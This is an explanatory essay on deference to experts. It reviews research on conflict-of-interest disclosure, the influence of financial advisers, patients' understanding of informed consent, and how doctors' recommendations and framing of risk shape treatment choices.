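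Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say, while others feel that a warning has made biased advice fair. In a later experiment, people did judge misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. People also find it hard to discount biased advice. In another study in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The students' answers still moved strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

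Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. For *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A's prizes included a $20 Amazon voucher, while die B's best prizes were worth $5. In a trial run without advisers, 98% of people preferred A. Conflicted advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B, and most recommended B. Of the choosers who received that advice, 53% followed it when the adviser didn't disclose the conflict and 81% when the adviser did.

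These choosers could read both lists of prizes, so they were not fooled. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to help the adviser, as if the disclosure were a request for a favour. Refusing may also feel like an accusation. In a role-play that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people listened to a recorded "doctor" recommend a treatment. If he said he would profit from it, they trusted him less but felt more uncomfortable turning him down.

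The prizes were trivial and the advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose, so the size of the effect may differ in a clinic. Other experiments found that disclosure works better when people can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback. But Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. Patients rarely have such clear evidence, and most doctors with a conflict probably believe their own advice.

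The pressure in the dice experiments fell when someone other than the adviser gave the warning, when choosers decided in private, and when they could change their minds later. Doctors could adopt all three fairly easily. The woman in Newcastle who signed her second consent form on the morning of heart surgery had little time or privacy to reconsider. Loewenstein and colleagues still think people deserve to know about conflicts of interest, but warn that disclosure should not replace efforts to remove the conflicts.

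### How much a portfolio depends on the adviser

Suitability rules assume that an adviser learns what a client wants and tailors her advice to it. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Retail Financial Advice*, using the records of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The clients had answered questions about their income, goals and tolerance for risk. The researchers looked at how much of each portfolio was in shares, which are riskier than bonds or cash.

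The answers did affect portfolios, with clients who had the lowest tolerance for risk holding about 40% in shares and those with the highest holding about 80%. But all the recorded traits together, including age and financial knowledge, explained only 12% of the variation between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. A client who moved from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th could expect to hold an extra 20 percentage points in shares.

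Foerster and colleagues tested whether cautious clients simply seek out cautious advisers by following clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or resigned. After the switch, their portfolios became less like the typical portfolio of the old adviser's clients and more like that of the new adviser's clients. Something similar seems to happen in medicine, where patients in one region may be far more likely to have an operation than similar patients in another.

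The finding is slightly less damning than it looks, because client and adviser mattered about equally in a 2014 version of the study. In that version, Foerster and colleagues also accounted for everything stable about each client who had to switch, including what the questionnaire had missed. The client's identity alone then explained 31% of the variation, the adviser's alone 30%, and the two together 48%. The comparison with 12% is therefore partly a result of how little a form picks up of a person's attitude to risk.

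An adviser's own portfolio was the best predictor of her influence on her clients. If she held an extra 10 percentage points in shares, her clients held about 2.5 points more than their own traits would predict. Mulley and colleagues tell doctors not to ask what they would choose for themselves, but these advisers seem to have done roughly what that advice warns against. Their clients paid about 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for life-cycle funds, which automatically shift savings from shares to bonds as people age.

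### Advisers who believe their own advice

Commissions are the obvious explanation for such expensive advice. In an audit study published in 2012, the economists Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers. Some said they had invested in whatever had recently done well, and others said they held cheap, diversified index funds, which track the market. Advisers encouraged the first group to keep chasing past returns. They also steered clients towards actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments for a higher fee, even if the client already had a good, cheap portfolio. The visitors followed a script, so the advisers could not have been responding to what real clients had asked for.

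In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that many Canadian advisers recommended expensive funds because they believed in them, rather than out of self-interest. Two firms gave the researchers records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients, along with most of the advisers' personal accounts. The advisers had bought the same kind of funds for themselves. Their own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds, and after fees both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments.

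Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that many advisers were "misguided rather than conflicted". According to a 2018 version of their paper, advisers invested in much the same way after leaving the industry, and clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if she chose to show them. Both facts make it less likely that advisers bought expensive funds for themselves to reassure clients.

If so, a duty of loyalty would not help much, because these advisers already treated their clients as they treated themselves. Disclosure would not help either, since an adviser with no hidden motive could honestly tell her client that she had invested in the fund herself. A duty of care might help, but only if a regulator were willing to call her faith in active management unreasonable.

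The study does not directly test fiduciary duty, because Canadian law did not impose one on these advisers, who had only to deal fairly and honestly with clients and recommend suitable investments. Canada has since told advisers to put the client's interest first when they judge suitability. Linnainmaa and colleagues also do not rule out conflicts of interest elsewhere. They cite research on American estate agents, who keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' and sell them for more. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect such reforms to achieve less than policymakers hope, though they may still achieve something.

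### Knowing the client's interest and checking the duty

An expert can have a duty to serve a client's interest without knowing what that interest is. An adviser choosing between two similar funds hardly needs to ask, because practically nobody wants to pay more for the same thing. But how much of his savings the client should hold in shares depends on how he would feel if the shares lost a third of their value, and one adviser may honestly recommend 50% where another recommends 70%. Duties on the adviser can therefore spare the client from having to understand fund charges, but to serve him well the adviser must still ask what he values.

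Somebody also has to be able to tell whether the expert kept the duty, and a client usually can't. His fund may rise because the whole market did, and his satisfaction is a poor guide, as it was for Rosenthal's clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues needed 14 years of records to show how far these portfolios fell behind. Regulators can demand such records and compare the results with the return on a cheap fund, which is an advantage over leaving each client to protect himself.

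Medicine has no such benchmark for a decision that depends on the patient's values. An inspector could find out whether Susan's surgeon had a financial stake in her mastectomy and whether the operation went well, but probably couldn't tell from the notes that it was the wrong operation for her.

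## Do people understand what they agree to?

Critics of consent say many people sign forms they don't understand. Researchers have tested this since about 1980, mostly by quizzing people who had joined clinical trials. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 of these studies to estimate how many participants understood each part of what they had agreed to.

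| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| They did not have to take part | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Placebo (some people get a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

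Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, so some people may have known the trial was risky without knowing what the risks were.

Understanding had not improved in 30 years. Tam and colleagues suggest that it may be as high as it can get, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that there was too little data to show an improvement. The last explanation is plausible, because the studies' results varied so much that the confidence interval for the share of participants who understood randomisation runs from 41% to 63%. Another team published an update in 2024, but the journal retracted it, citing possible manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

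*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found even wider differences in understanding. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% in one study to as many as 96% in another. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones knew that taking part was voluntary.

A wrong answer about voluntariness may reflect fear rather than misunderstanding. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients in poorer countries are afraid to refuse or withdraw because their doctor might disapprove. A clearer consent form won't remove that fear if the patient has good reason for it.

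### Mistaking research for treatment

A doctor normally chooses the drug she thinks best for her patient. A clinical trial may instead assign the drug at random, and its main aim is to learn something that will help future patients. A participant who thinks the trial's doctors are simply giving him the best available care has what bioethicists call a therapeutic misconception.

Tam and colleagues used a narrower definition, under which participants have the misconception if they don't realise that the treatment may not work. By this measure, 62.4% of participants didn't have it. The misconception was more common in phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose on a small number of people.

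People can know they are in a trial and still have the misconception. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 50 American cancer patients who all knew they were in a research project. Only 20% understood that the benefit was uncertain and that taking part added risks. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* reports on 80 men who had been offered a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% knew that the trial compared two treatments, but fewer than half answered correctly about its risks or its unproven nature.

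The misconception matters for deference because such a patient thinks he has left the choice of treatment to an expert acting for him, when he has agreed to have it made at random. He might have joined the trial anyway, perhaps to help other patients, but he hasn't been able to make that decision.

### Chemotherapy that cannot cure

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska expect people to understand ordinary treatment no better than they understand research, since doctors probably explain trials more thoroughly. Evidence from two well-studied treatments suggests this is right.

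Chemotherapy can add weeks or months to the life of someone whose lung or bowel cancer has spread, and may ease symptoms, but it does not cure the disease. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) studied 1,193 American patients who had chosen to have it, in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*. Interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. Of those with lung cancer, 69% gave an answer other than "not at all likely", as did 81% of those with bowel cancer.

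This standard is strict, since the researchers counted "a little likely", "don't know" and refusals to answer as inaccurate. They also acknowledge that some patients may have known the truth but not told the interviewer. But believing that a treatment might cure them can easily decide whether patients accept it. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but not for a substantially longer life without a cure.

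Patients who said they had controlled the decision themselves were not significantly better informed than those who had shared it or left it to the doctor. Giving patients the final say evidently does not ensure that they know the most important fact about the treatment.

Patients who thought their doctors communicated well more often had inaccurate expectations. Among those with lung cancer, 74% of the patients who gave a perfect score had inaccurate expectations, compared with 61% of those who gave the lowest scores. Weeks and colleagues suspect that doctors who correct false hopes may get lower ratings. Hopeful patients may also rate everyone more generously.

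### Stents that do not prevent heart attacks

Narrowed heart arteries can cause chest pain called angina. A cardiologist can widen the artery and prop it open with a small mesh tube called a stent. Trials have found that in patients with stable angina, the procedure may relieve the pain but does not prevent heart attacks or deaths.

Michael Rothberg and colleagues surveyed 153 patients at one hospital who had agreed to a possible stent. *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention* (2010) reports that 88% believed a stent would lower their risk of a heart attack. When the researchers gave 27 cardiologists hypothetical cases, 63% thought the benefit was limited to symptom relief. The survey was small, but *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* cites interviews with 1,650 patients in which 83% expected the procedure to help them live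 longer, although their cardiologists did not.

Many of these patients had probably never heard an accurate account of the benefits. In recordings described in *PCI for stable angina* (Rothberg, 2018), cardiologists explained the benefits accurately in only 5% of conversations and explicitly overstated them in 13%. In another 35%, they talked of "fixing" the problem, which left patients to assume that something dangerous needed fixing.

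In *The Effect of Information Presentation on Beliefs About the Benefits* (2014), Rothberg, Scherer and colleagues tested whether the false belief affects decisions. They asked 1,257 adults over 50 to imagine that they had mild angina and were seeing a cardiologist. Each participant read one of three versions of the conversation.

| What the cardiologist said about heart attacks | Believed a stent would prevent one | Chose a stent |
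|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| Stents do not prevent them | 38.7% | 48.7% |
| Why stents do not prevent them | 30.6% | 45.7% |

The reason is that most heart attacks start in parts of the artery that are not badly narrowed. Hearing this explanation reduced the share of people who chose a stent by about 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that the misunderstanding affects people's choices, though the illness was imaginary and so less frightening than a real one. Even after the explanation, three in ten still believed a stent would protect them.

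### Rewriting the form

A rewritten consent form helped in a trial by Ezekiel Emanuel, who also co-wrote the paper about the four doctors, although Ben-Shahar's claim that disclosure "cannot be fixed" implies that better forms won't help much. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used for a stroke-prevention trial in 30 countries. They cut it to 14 pages by removing repetition, using shorter words and sentences, and putting the risks in tables. They also wrote a 3-page version based on a draft template from the US Food and Drug Administration.

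The researchers randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the forms and imagine they were patients considering the trial. The participants then answered 14 questions without being able to look back.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
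| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form got about two more questions right than readers of the long one. The short form was no better overall than the long one, although it was as easy to read as the medium form. It may have left out too much, and more of its readers wanted to know about the study's procedures.

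About 95% of participants felt well informed, whichever form they had read. Among those who read the long form, 93% felt well informed, but fewer than a third knew the drug's most common risk. So a doctor learns very little when a patient answers yes to "Do you feel you understand?" Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a similar gap in an Argentine study, where 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high but only 14.3% had a high score.

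Feeling informed is weak evidence of understanding, but it is some evidence. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults an imaginary consent form and found a correlation of 0.35 between how well they thought they understood it and how well they scored. People who felt more confident tended to know more, but there were many exceptions.

The Emanuel trial tested only the written form. Real patients can ask questions, and a good conversation might make up for a bad form. But the trial's participants were healthy and knew a test was coming. A frightened patient might take in less. Tam and colleagues found that critically ill people were less likely to understand a study's nature or name one of its risks.

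### Adding a video

*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) tested video on people deciding whether to join a real study of obesity and heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned 1,535 people to an 11-page online text, either alone or with a video of about 13 minutes. The video had the same script whether the presenter was a doctor, an actor playing a patient or an animation.

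Of the 884 people who agreed to join and took the test, 86.4% got at least five of seven questions right. Among those given only the text, 87.3% did, and none of the videos made a significant difference. This fits an older review of trials of 54 interventions. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) found that better forms and longer discussions were more effective than multimedia.

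The high pass rate does not show that online consent has solved the problem. Most of the questions were about the consent process, such as whether people could withdraw or ask questions, which participants in other trials also understood best. The study was minimally invasive, and nobody tested the people who declined. Because so many people passed with the text alone, adding a video could have helped only a little.

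### What a wrong answer shows

Most of these tests partly measure memory. Someone who thought carefully about a risk and accepted it might forget it within a month and fail the test, even though they understood the risk when they consented. Some of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed tested people up to five years after they consented. Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk.

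People also remember being told things that nobody told them. In the stent experiment, 52% of those whose imaginary cardiologist had said nothing about heart attacks recalled him saying that the procedure would prevent one, according to *PCI for stable angina*. Patients' memories are therefore an unreliable guide to what their doctors told them.

Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions can overstate how well people understand, because people can recognise or guess the answer. Tam and colleagues found lower scores on several topics when participants had to answer in their own words.

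A more useful test asks about the fact most likely to determine the decision. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, gave such a test to healthy Bengali and Sylheti speakers in London. Participants read a Bengali translation of an easy-read booklet and imagined helping a friend with myeloma, a blood cancer that treatment can slow but not cure. Only 19 of 121 people (15.7%) correctly answered both questions about the aim of treatment. On the true-or-false question of whether the medicines could cure myeloma, 44% were right, slightly worse than guessing.

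One or two weeks later, 91 of them had a mock consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. Although everyone had an interpreter, those with a form in both languages were more likely to understand afterwards that the treatment would not cure the disease (60.0%, compared with 34.8% of those whose form was only in English).

### How much understanding is enough

There is no agreed pass mark for consent. Gouda and colleagues chose five out of seven, while Tănase and colleagues note that their test has no validated threshold. A pass mark based on a total score also gives every fact equal weight. A cancer patient could answer 13 of 14 questions correctly and still believe that chemotherapy will cure her.

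If the point of understanding is to help people choose well by their own values, they need to know each fact only accurately enough to make the right choice. The earlier prostate example can show how accurate that is. One man minded sexual dysfunction twice as much as he valued relief, so waiting was worth 0.30 to him. If he believes that surgery causes dysfunction with probability p, he will value surgery at:

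0.80 − 2p

He would rightly choose to wait as long as he thought p was above 25%. The true figure was 30%, so a small mistake could lead him to the wrong treatment. The other man minded dysfunction only half as much as he valued relief. Waiting was worth 0.375 to him and surgery was worth 0.80 − 0.5p, so he would rightly choose surgery unless he thought p was above 85%. He could believe the risk was 60%, fail any reasonable test of understanding and still choose well.

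The same mistake can be harmless for one patient and serious for another, and a doctor can't tell which without knowing what the patient values. This standard may be too lenient for people who defend consent as a right to govern one's own life, because a patient who reaches the right treatment through a mistake has exercised little control over the decision. But it is stricter than the view of consent as mere permission, which requires only a fair chance to understand.

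### What would settle the dispute

Defenders of current practice can argue that patients understand the few facts that matter to them and forget the rest, while critics can reply that patients often miss exactly those facts. An average score on a memory test can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't show which facts each patient missed.

A better study would ask real patients, just before they decided, to explain in their own words the two or three facts most likely to change their minds. Doctors would correct any mistakes. Researchers would then compare these patients' choices with those of similar patients whose doctors had not checked, since it would be wrong to discover a mistake and leave it uncorrected. Hospitals could introduce the checks at different times, in random order, to create the two groups.

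The low scores would matter much less if the checks hardly changed what people chose. But if the checks changed choices as much as in the stent experiment, many patients would be having treatments they would have refused. Rothberg's recordings provide some evidence for a large effect, since 31% of patients chose the procedure when the cardiologist discussed alternatives, compared with 89% when he did not. However, hesitant patients heard more about the alternatives because they asked more questions, and some of them might have refused anyway.

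## How far the expert's recommendation and wording settle the choice

A patient who understands his options may still choose whichever one his doctor recommends. This is often sensible, since the doctor probably knows more about the treatments than he does. But it is a problem if he gives up what he wants because she would want something else. Doctors also influence patients by how they phrase a risk or which treatment they describe first, sometimes without meaning to.

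### Experiments on advice

In *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary medical decisions in which one treatment was obviously better for their health. Sometimes the doctor recommended the better treatment, sometimes the worse one, and sometimes made no recommendation. Bad advice led people away from the treatment they chose without advice. Some may have assumed that the doctor knew something the questionnaire had left out, which would often be a fair assumption in a real clinic.

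In other experiments, neither option was better. Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, asked 201 people, mostly students, to imagine that they had torn a knee ligament, an injury for which surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well for most people. Participants read about both treatments and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. They then heard a recorded doctor explain the options and recommend one, chosen at random. Preferences moved towards the recommended treatment, even though participants knew that their own priorities should count. An earlier experiment on the same injury, with 194 laypeople, included a group who heard no recommendation. It also found that advice changed which treatment people preferred.

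In a similar test with real patients, researchers asked 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis to choose between two imaginary drugs, then told them that a clinician recommended the other one. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis switched. Those who switched were less satisfied with their decision than those who didn't, which suggests that some had given up something they wanted. But people with weak preferences may be more likely to switch and less happy with any choice. Some patients might also have changed their answer without any advice.

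Even a mild remark from a doctor can shift people's preferences. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 684 Dutch people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In half of the videos he added that he had "very good experiences" with one of them. The remark had a small effect, moving the average preference 0.6 points towards that treatment on a scale from 0 to 10. Viewers who heard it felt they had just as much say in the decision as those who didn't, so a patient's feeling that he was free to choose is weak evidence that nobody steered him. Most viewers (81%) said they would welcome being influenced at least to some extent.

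People sometimes rebel against advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, had 130 students choose between four granola bars after reading scores for taste and calories. One bar tasted better than a similar one and had fewer calories. When a health magazine recommended this bar, 71% of students chose it, but when the magazine advised strongly against it, 93% did. The students could see from the scores that the advice against the bar was wrong, and they lost nothing by ignoring it, but a patient can rarely check a doctor's advice so easily.

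### Men with early prostate cancer

These experiments used imaginary decisions, but *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) studied real ones at four American veterans' hospitals. The patients were men with early prostate cancer, which a doctor can treat at once with surgery or radiation, or monitor with regular tests, an approach called active surveillance. Treatment can cause impotence and urinary problems, while active surveillance means living with an untreated cancer.

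Every man received a decision aid and told the researchers which treatments he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer. The researchers then recorded his appointment with a urologist and later checked his medical records. They learned which treatment 216 of the men had and excluded five who had something other than surgery, radiation or surveillance.

| What the urologist recommended | Men | Had surgery or radiation |
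|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Both equally, or neither | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Active surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The men's first preferences predicted neither the treatment they had nor the urologist's recommendation, which depended mainly on the man's age and on how aggressive the tumour looked under a microscope. Urologists recommended surveillance to only two of the 41 men who had leaned towards it. Urologists asked about erections or sexual activity in 67% of appointments, but asked how important sex was to the man in only 12%.

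A few patients resisted their urologists' advice. One fairly young man with a riskier tumour chose surveillance because he could "not afford to miss work right now".

An important weakness of the study is that the men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer. A man who prefers waiting may reasonably change his mind when he learns that his tumour is a more dangerous kind. Scherr and colleagues also point out that a 2012 guideline did not list surveillance as an option for men with such tumours who could expect to live more than ten years. Most of the urologists were trainees, who may have kept to medical facts because they felt surer of them. But this does not explain why a man's interest in sex made no difference to the advice he got, since a man who cares a lot about sex has more to lose from surgery.

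A later study of 250 men found much the same, according to Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions*. Before their appointments, the men answered questions about how they valued a longer life, quality of life and a quick recovery. The doctor's recommendation predicted whether a man had active treatment, but his answers did not. The men were still satisfied with their care. The researchers suggested that doctors might have taken the men's priorities into account when advising them.

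They could be right. If a doctor tailors her advice to what each patient wants, then patients' preferences will add nothing to a statistical model that already includes the advice. Scherr and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing preferences before adding the recommendations to their model, and still found no effect.

Preferences mattered much more in the 1995 study by Barry and colleagues of men with enlarged prostates. Those who rated their symptoms negatively were far more likely to have surgery. The men in this study had lived with their symptoms and did not have cancer, so they were probably surer of what they wanted and less afraid to insist on it.

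### How doctors present one option as the plan

Doctors give fewer orders than they used to. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes recordings from the 1960s in which doctors mostly said things like "Take this to the chemist". Many now list the options, but they can still do so in a way that leads to one answer. *Generating the perception of choice* analyses a consultation in which a neurologist tells a patient that they could ignore an unexpected test result or investigate it. The neurologist then recommends investigating and carries on talking, so the patient has no chance to state a preference.

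Politi, Saunders and colleagues (2021), in *An absence of equipoise*, studied 142 recorded conversations between surgeons and women with early breast cancer who could all choose between removing the tumour and removing the breast. Surgeons who worked as usual announced a treatment in 51% of their conversations. One told a nurse, "we're going to do a right lumpectomy on her", in front of the patient and before discussing it with her. Other surgeons had trained in shared decision-making and used a printed comparison of the two operations. These surgeons all described the operations as comparable, but they still announced a treatment in 36% of their conversations, and the difference from 51% could be due to chance.

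Advice can be harder to spot than this. Engelhardt, Pieterse and Stiggelbout describe 105 recorded consultations about drug treatment after breast cancer surgery in *Implicit persuasion in medical decision-making*. They found subtle steering in every one, usually towards treatment. In two-thirds, the oncologist described side effects only after the decision. In eight out of ten, the oncologist presented the advice as the view of a group, saying, for example, "As a profession we have decided that…". This may be true, but a patient who wants to decline then has to disagree with a whole profession.

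The same oncologist might describe hormone therapy in two ways. Oncologists generally made it sound harmless ("you just have to take a little tablet every day"), but when they seemed keen on chemotherapy instead, they stressed that it was less harmless than people think.

Differences between patients could explain some of the differences between conversations. In *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment*, van de Water, Scholten and colleagues (2025) removed most of the patient differences by sending actors with nearly identical stories to 20 Dutch clinicians. Each actor played a 76-year-old man with cancer of the gullet. All 20 clinicians began with chemotherapy and radiation followed by surgery and explained it at length, and many called it something like "the gold standard". Most clinicians mentioned other treatments only halfway through or later, and one mentioned none.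 They discussed anywhere from zero to 11 side effects and complications.

The clinicians had a good reason to favour surgery. Up to half of patients who have it survive five years, compared with about 15% of those who have only chemotherapy and radiation. But surgery can be followed by months of trouble eating and sleeping, and a 76-year-old might not want to spend his time that way. The clinicians could defend their recommendation more easily than the variation in what they told the same patient about it.

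### Trusting a doctor's knowledge and adopting her values

When a doctor recommends surgery, her patient learns something about both how well she thinks it works and how she weighs the results, but he usually can't tell the two apart.

For the man in the earlier prostate example, who minded sexual dysfunction twice as much as he valued relief, waiting was worth 0.30 and surgery only 0.20. If his urologist recommends surgery anyway, he might infer that her own patients do better than average. If 20% of them develop dysfunction after surgery instead of 30%, surgery is worth 0.80 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 to him, and he is right to follow her advice. But she may have recommended surgery only because she assumes that he minds dysfunction as little as her other patients do. In that case, her advice gives him no reason to change his estimate of the risk, and he will have the wrong treatment if he follows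 it.

Both men end up following their doctor, so comparing what patients first wanted with the treatment they had cannot separate these cases. Experiments that assign advice at random are better at showing that advice causes the change, but they don't show why. Even if the researchers tell a participant that two treatments work equally well, he might still suspect that the doctor had noticed something about his knee.

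One way to tell why advice changed a patient's choice is to ask him, before and after the advice, how likely he thinks each outcome is and how much he would mind it. If he now expects fewer complications, he has trusted the doctor's knowledge. If he changes his choice but none of his estimates or priorities, he has just done as she said. A patient whose priorities change to match the advice is harder to interpret. The doctor may have persuaded him, as Emanuel and Emanuel think a good doctor sometimes should, or he may be talking himself into a decision he has already made.

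Researchers could also vary what they tell participants about the basis for a doctor's advice. They might tell half that the doctor had seen their scans, and the other half that she had seen only the same information they had and was going by her own priorities. If both groups followed her equally often, they would be deferring to her values as well as her knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that people trust doctors for poor reasons. In *The Effect of Physicians' Treatment Recommendations on Their Epistemic Authority* (2015), 631 people read about a surgeon, orthopaedist or dentist advising a patient. They considered the doctor more of an authority when he recommended treatment than when he advised against it or told the patient to wait. If real patients judge doctors this way, a urologist who advises waiting will find it harder to convince a man than a urologist who offers to operate.

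### Why doctors should still give advice

Doctors can still say what they recommend. Most of the cancer patients interviewed for *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer* wanted a recommendation, and one said that "many people get frustrated when a doctor won't tell them what they recommend". In *What would you recommend doctor?*, clinicians told 25 patients with early breast cancer that they could choose between two treatments with equal survival. Eight of the patients, or their partners, tried to hand the decision back, and one patient did so five times.

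A patient who asks for advice may still want to make the decision with the doctor. In *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020) surveyed 7,169 men with prostate cancer and found that 62% preferred to decide together with their doctor and only 5.5% preferred a passive role. Deciding together would normally include hearing what the doctor thinks.

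A doctor who gives no recommendation may still influence her patient. He will try to guess her opinion from her tone or how long she spends discussing each treatment, and he may guess wrong. Engelhardt and colleagues regard this as worse than open advice, because the doctor and patient cannot correct a guess they have not discussed. If she says, "I would lean towards surgery", he can at least ask her why.

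Patients often ask what the doctor would do in their place, and her answer may differ from her advice. In one experiment, 698 doctors considered treatment for a dangerous strain of flu. Of those who imagined being the patient, 62.9% chose the option with the higher death rate, presumably to avoid the other option's side effects. Only 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. It isn't clear which answer is better for the patient, who may not share the doctor's feelings about the risk of death or the side effects.

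### Ninety survive or ten die

Even a doctor who gives no advice has to describe the treatments somehow. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) reports an experiment in which patients, doctors and graduate students were asked to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage.

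| Alive out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After the treatment itself | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Others read how many would have died: 10 during surgery and none during radiation, 32 and 23 within a year, and 66 and 78 within five years. The two versions contain the same information, yet 18% of people chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. The wording swayed doctors as much as patients. Ten deaths during surgery compared with none seems to frighten people more than 90 survivors compared with 100.

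This is called framing. It is a more awkward finding than the power of advice, because a patient can't have good reason to trust one version more than the other. The two groups knew the same facts and presumably had much the same values, since the researchers assigned the versions at random.

Later reviews suggest that the effect is usually smaller than in McNeil's experiment, where the odds of preferring surgery were about 3.6 times as high when people read about survival instead of deaths. *Describing Treatment Effects to Patients* (Moxey, O'Connell and colleagues, 2003) combined several such experiments and found that the odds were about 1.5 times as high. If half of patients would choose surgery after reading about deaths, about 60% would choose it after reading about survival. The review found weaker effects in better studies and in studies of real decisions. *Framing of Health Information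 Messages* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a Cochrane review, found little consistent effect on what people did, although many of its studies were about habits such as attending screening, not choices between treatments.

Framing probably changes the decisions of a minority of patients, likely those who find the choice close. These are also the cases where patients' own values should matter most.

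### Large percentages and small numbers

Whether risks are presented in relative or absolute terms seems to matter more than whether outcomes are described as survival or death. Swindell and colleagues recommended relative figures for persuading women to have mammograms, and they were right that such figures are more persuasive. In a second Cochrane review, *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (2011), Akl and colleagues found that people thought a benefit was larger, and were more easily persuaded by it, when they saw the relative reduction rather than the absolute one.

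A doctor's wording is most misleading when it mixes relative and absolute risks. Suppose a drug reduces strokes over ten years from 4 in 100 people to 3, and increases serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2. She could say it cuts strokes by a quarter and causes only one extra bleed per 100 people. She could also say it prevents one stroke per 100 people but doubles the risk of a serious bleed. Both statements are true, but a patient would probably want the drug after hearing the first and refuse it after hearing the second.

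Many doctors give no figures. In recordings for *Talking about treatment benefits, harms, and what matters to patients*, cancer clinicians typically mentioned eight possible harms of radiotherapy but put a number on a harm only 17% of the time, and patients typically remembered two of the harms afterwards.

Doctors can convey their own opinion when they describe risks with words like "small" and "quite substantial". In *Use of Persuasive Language in Communication of Risk During Prostate Cancer Treatment*, Naser-Tavakolian, Gale and colleagues (2024) took 496 remarks about prognosis, life expectancy and side effects from consultations with 40 men. Readers tried to guess from a single remark which treatment the doctor had recommended. About half of the remarks contained persuasive language, and for those the readers guessed correctly 91% of the time. Doctors who favoured surgery or radiation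 played down the side effects and stressed the danger of the cancer, while doctors who favoured monitoring did the opposite.

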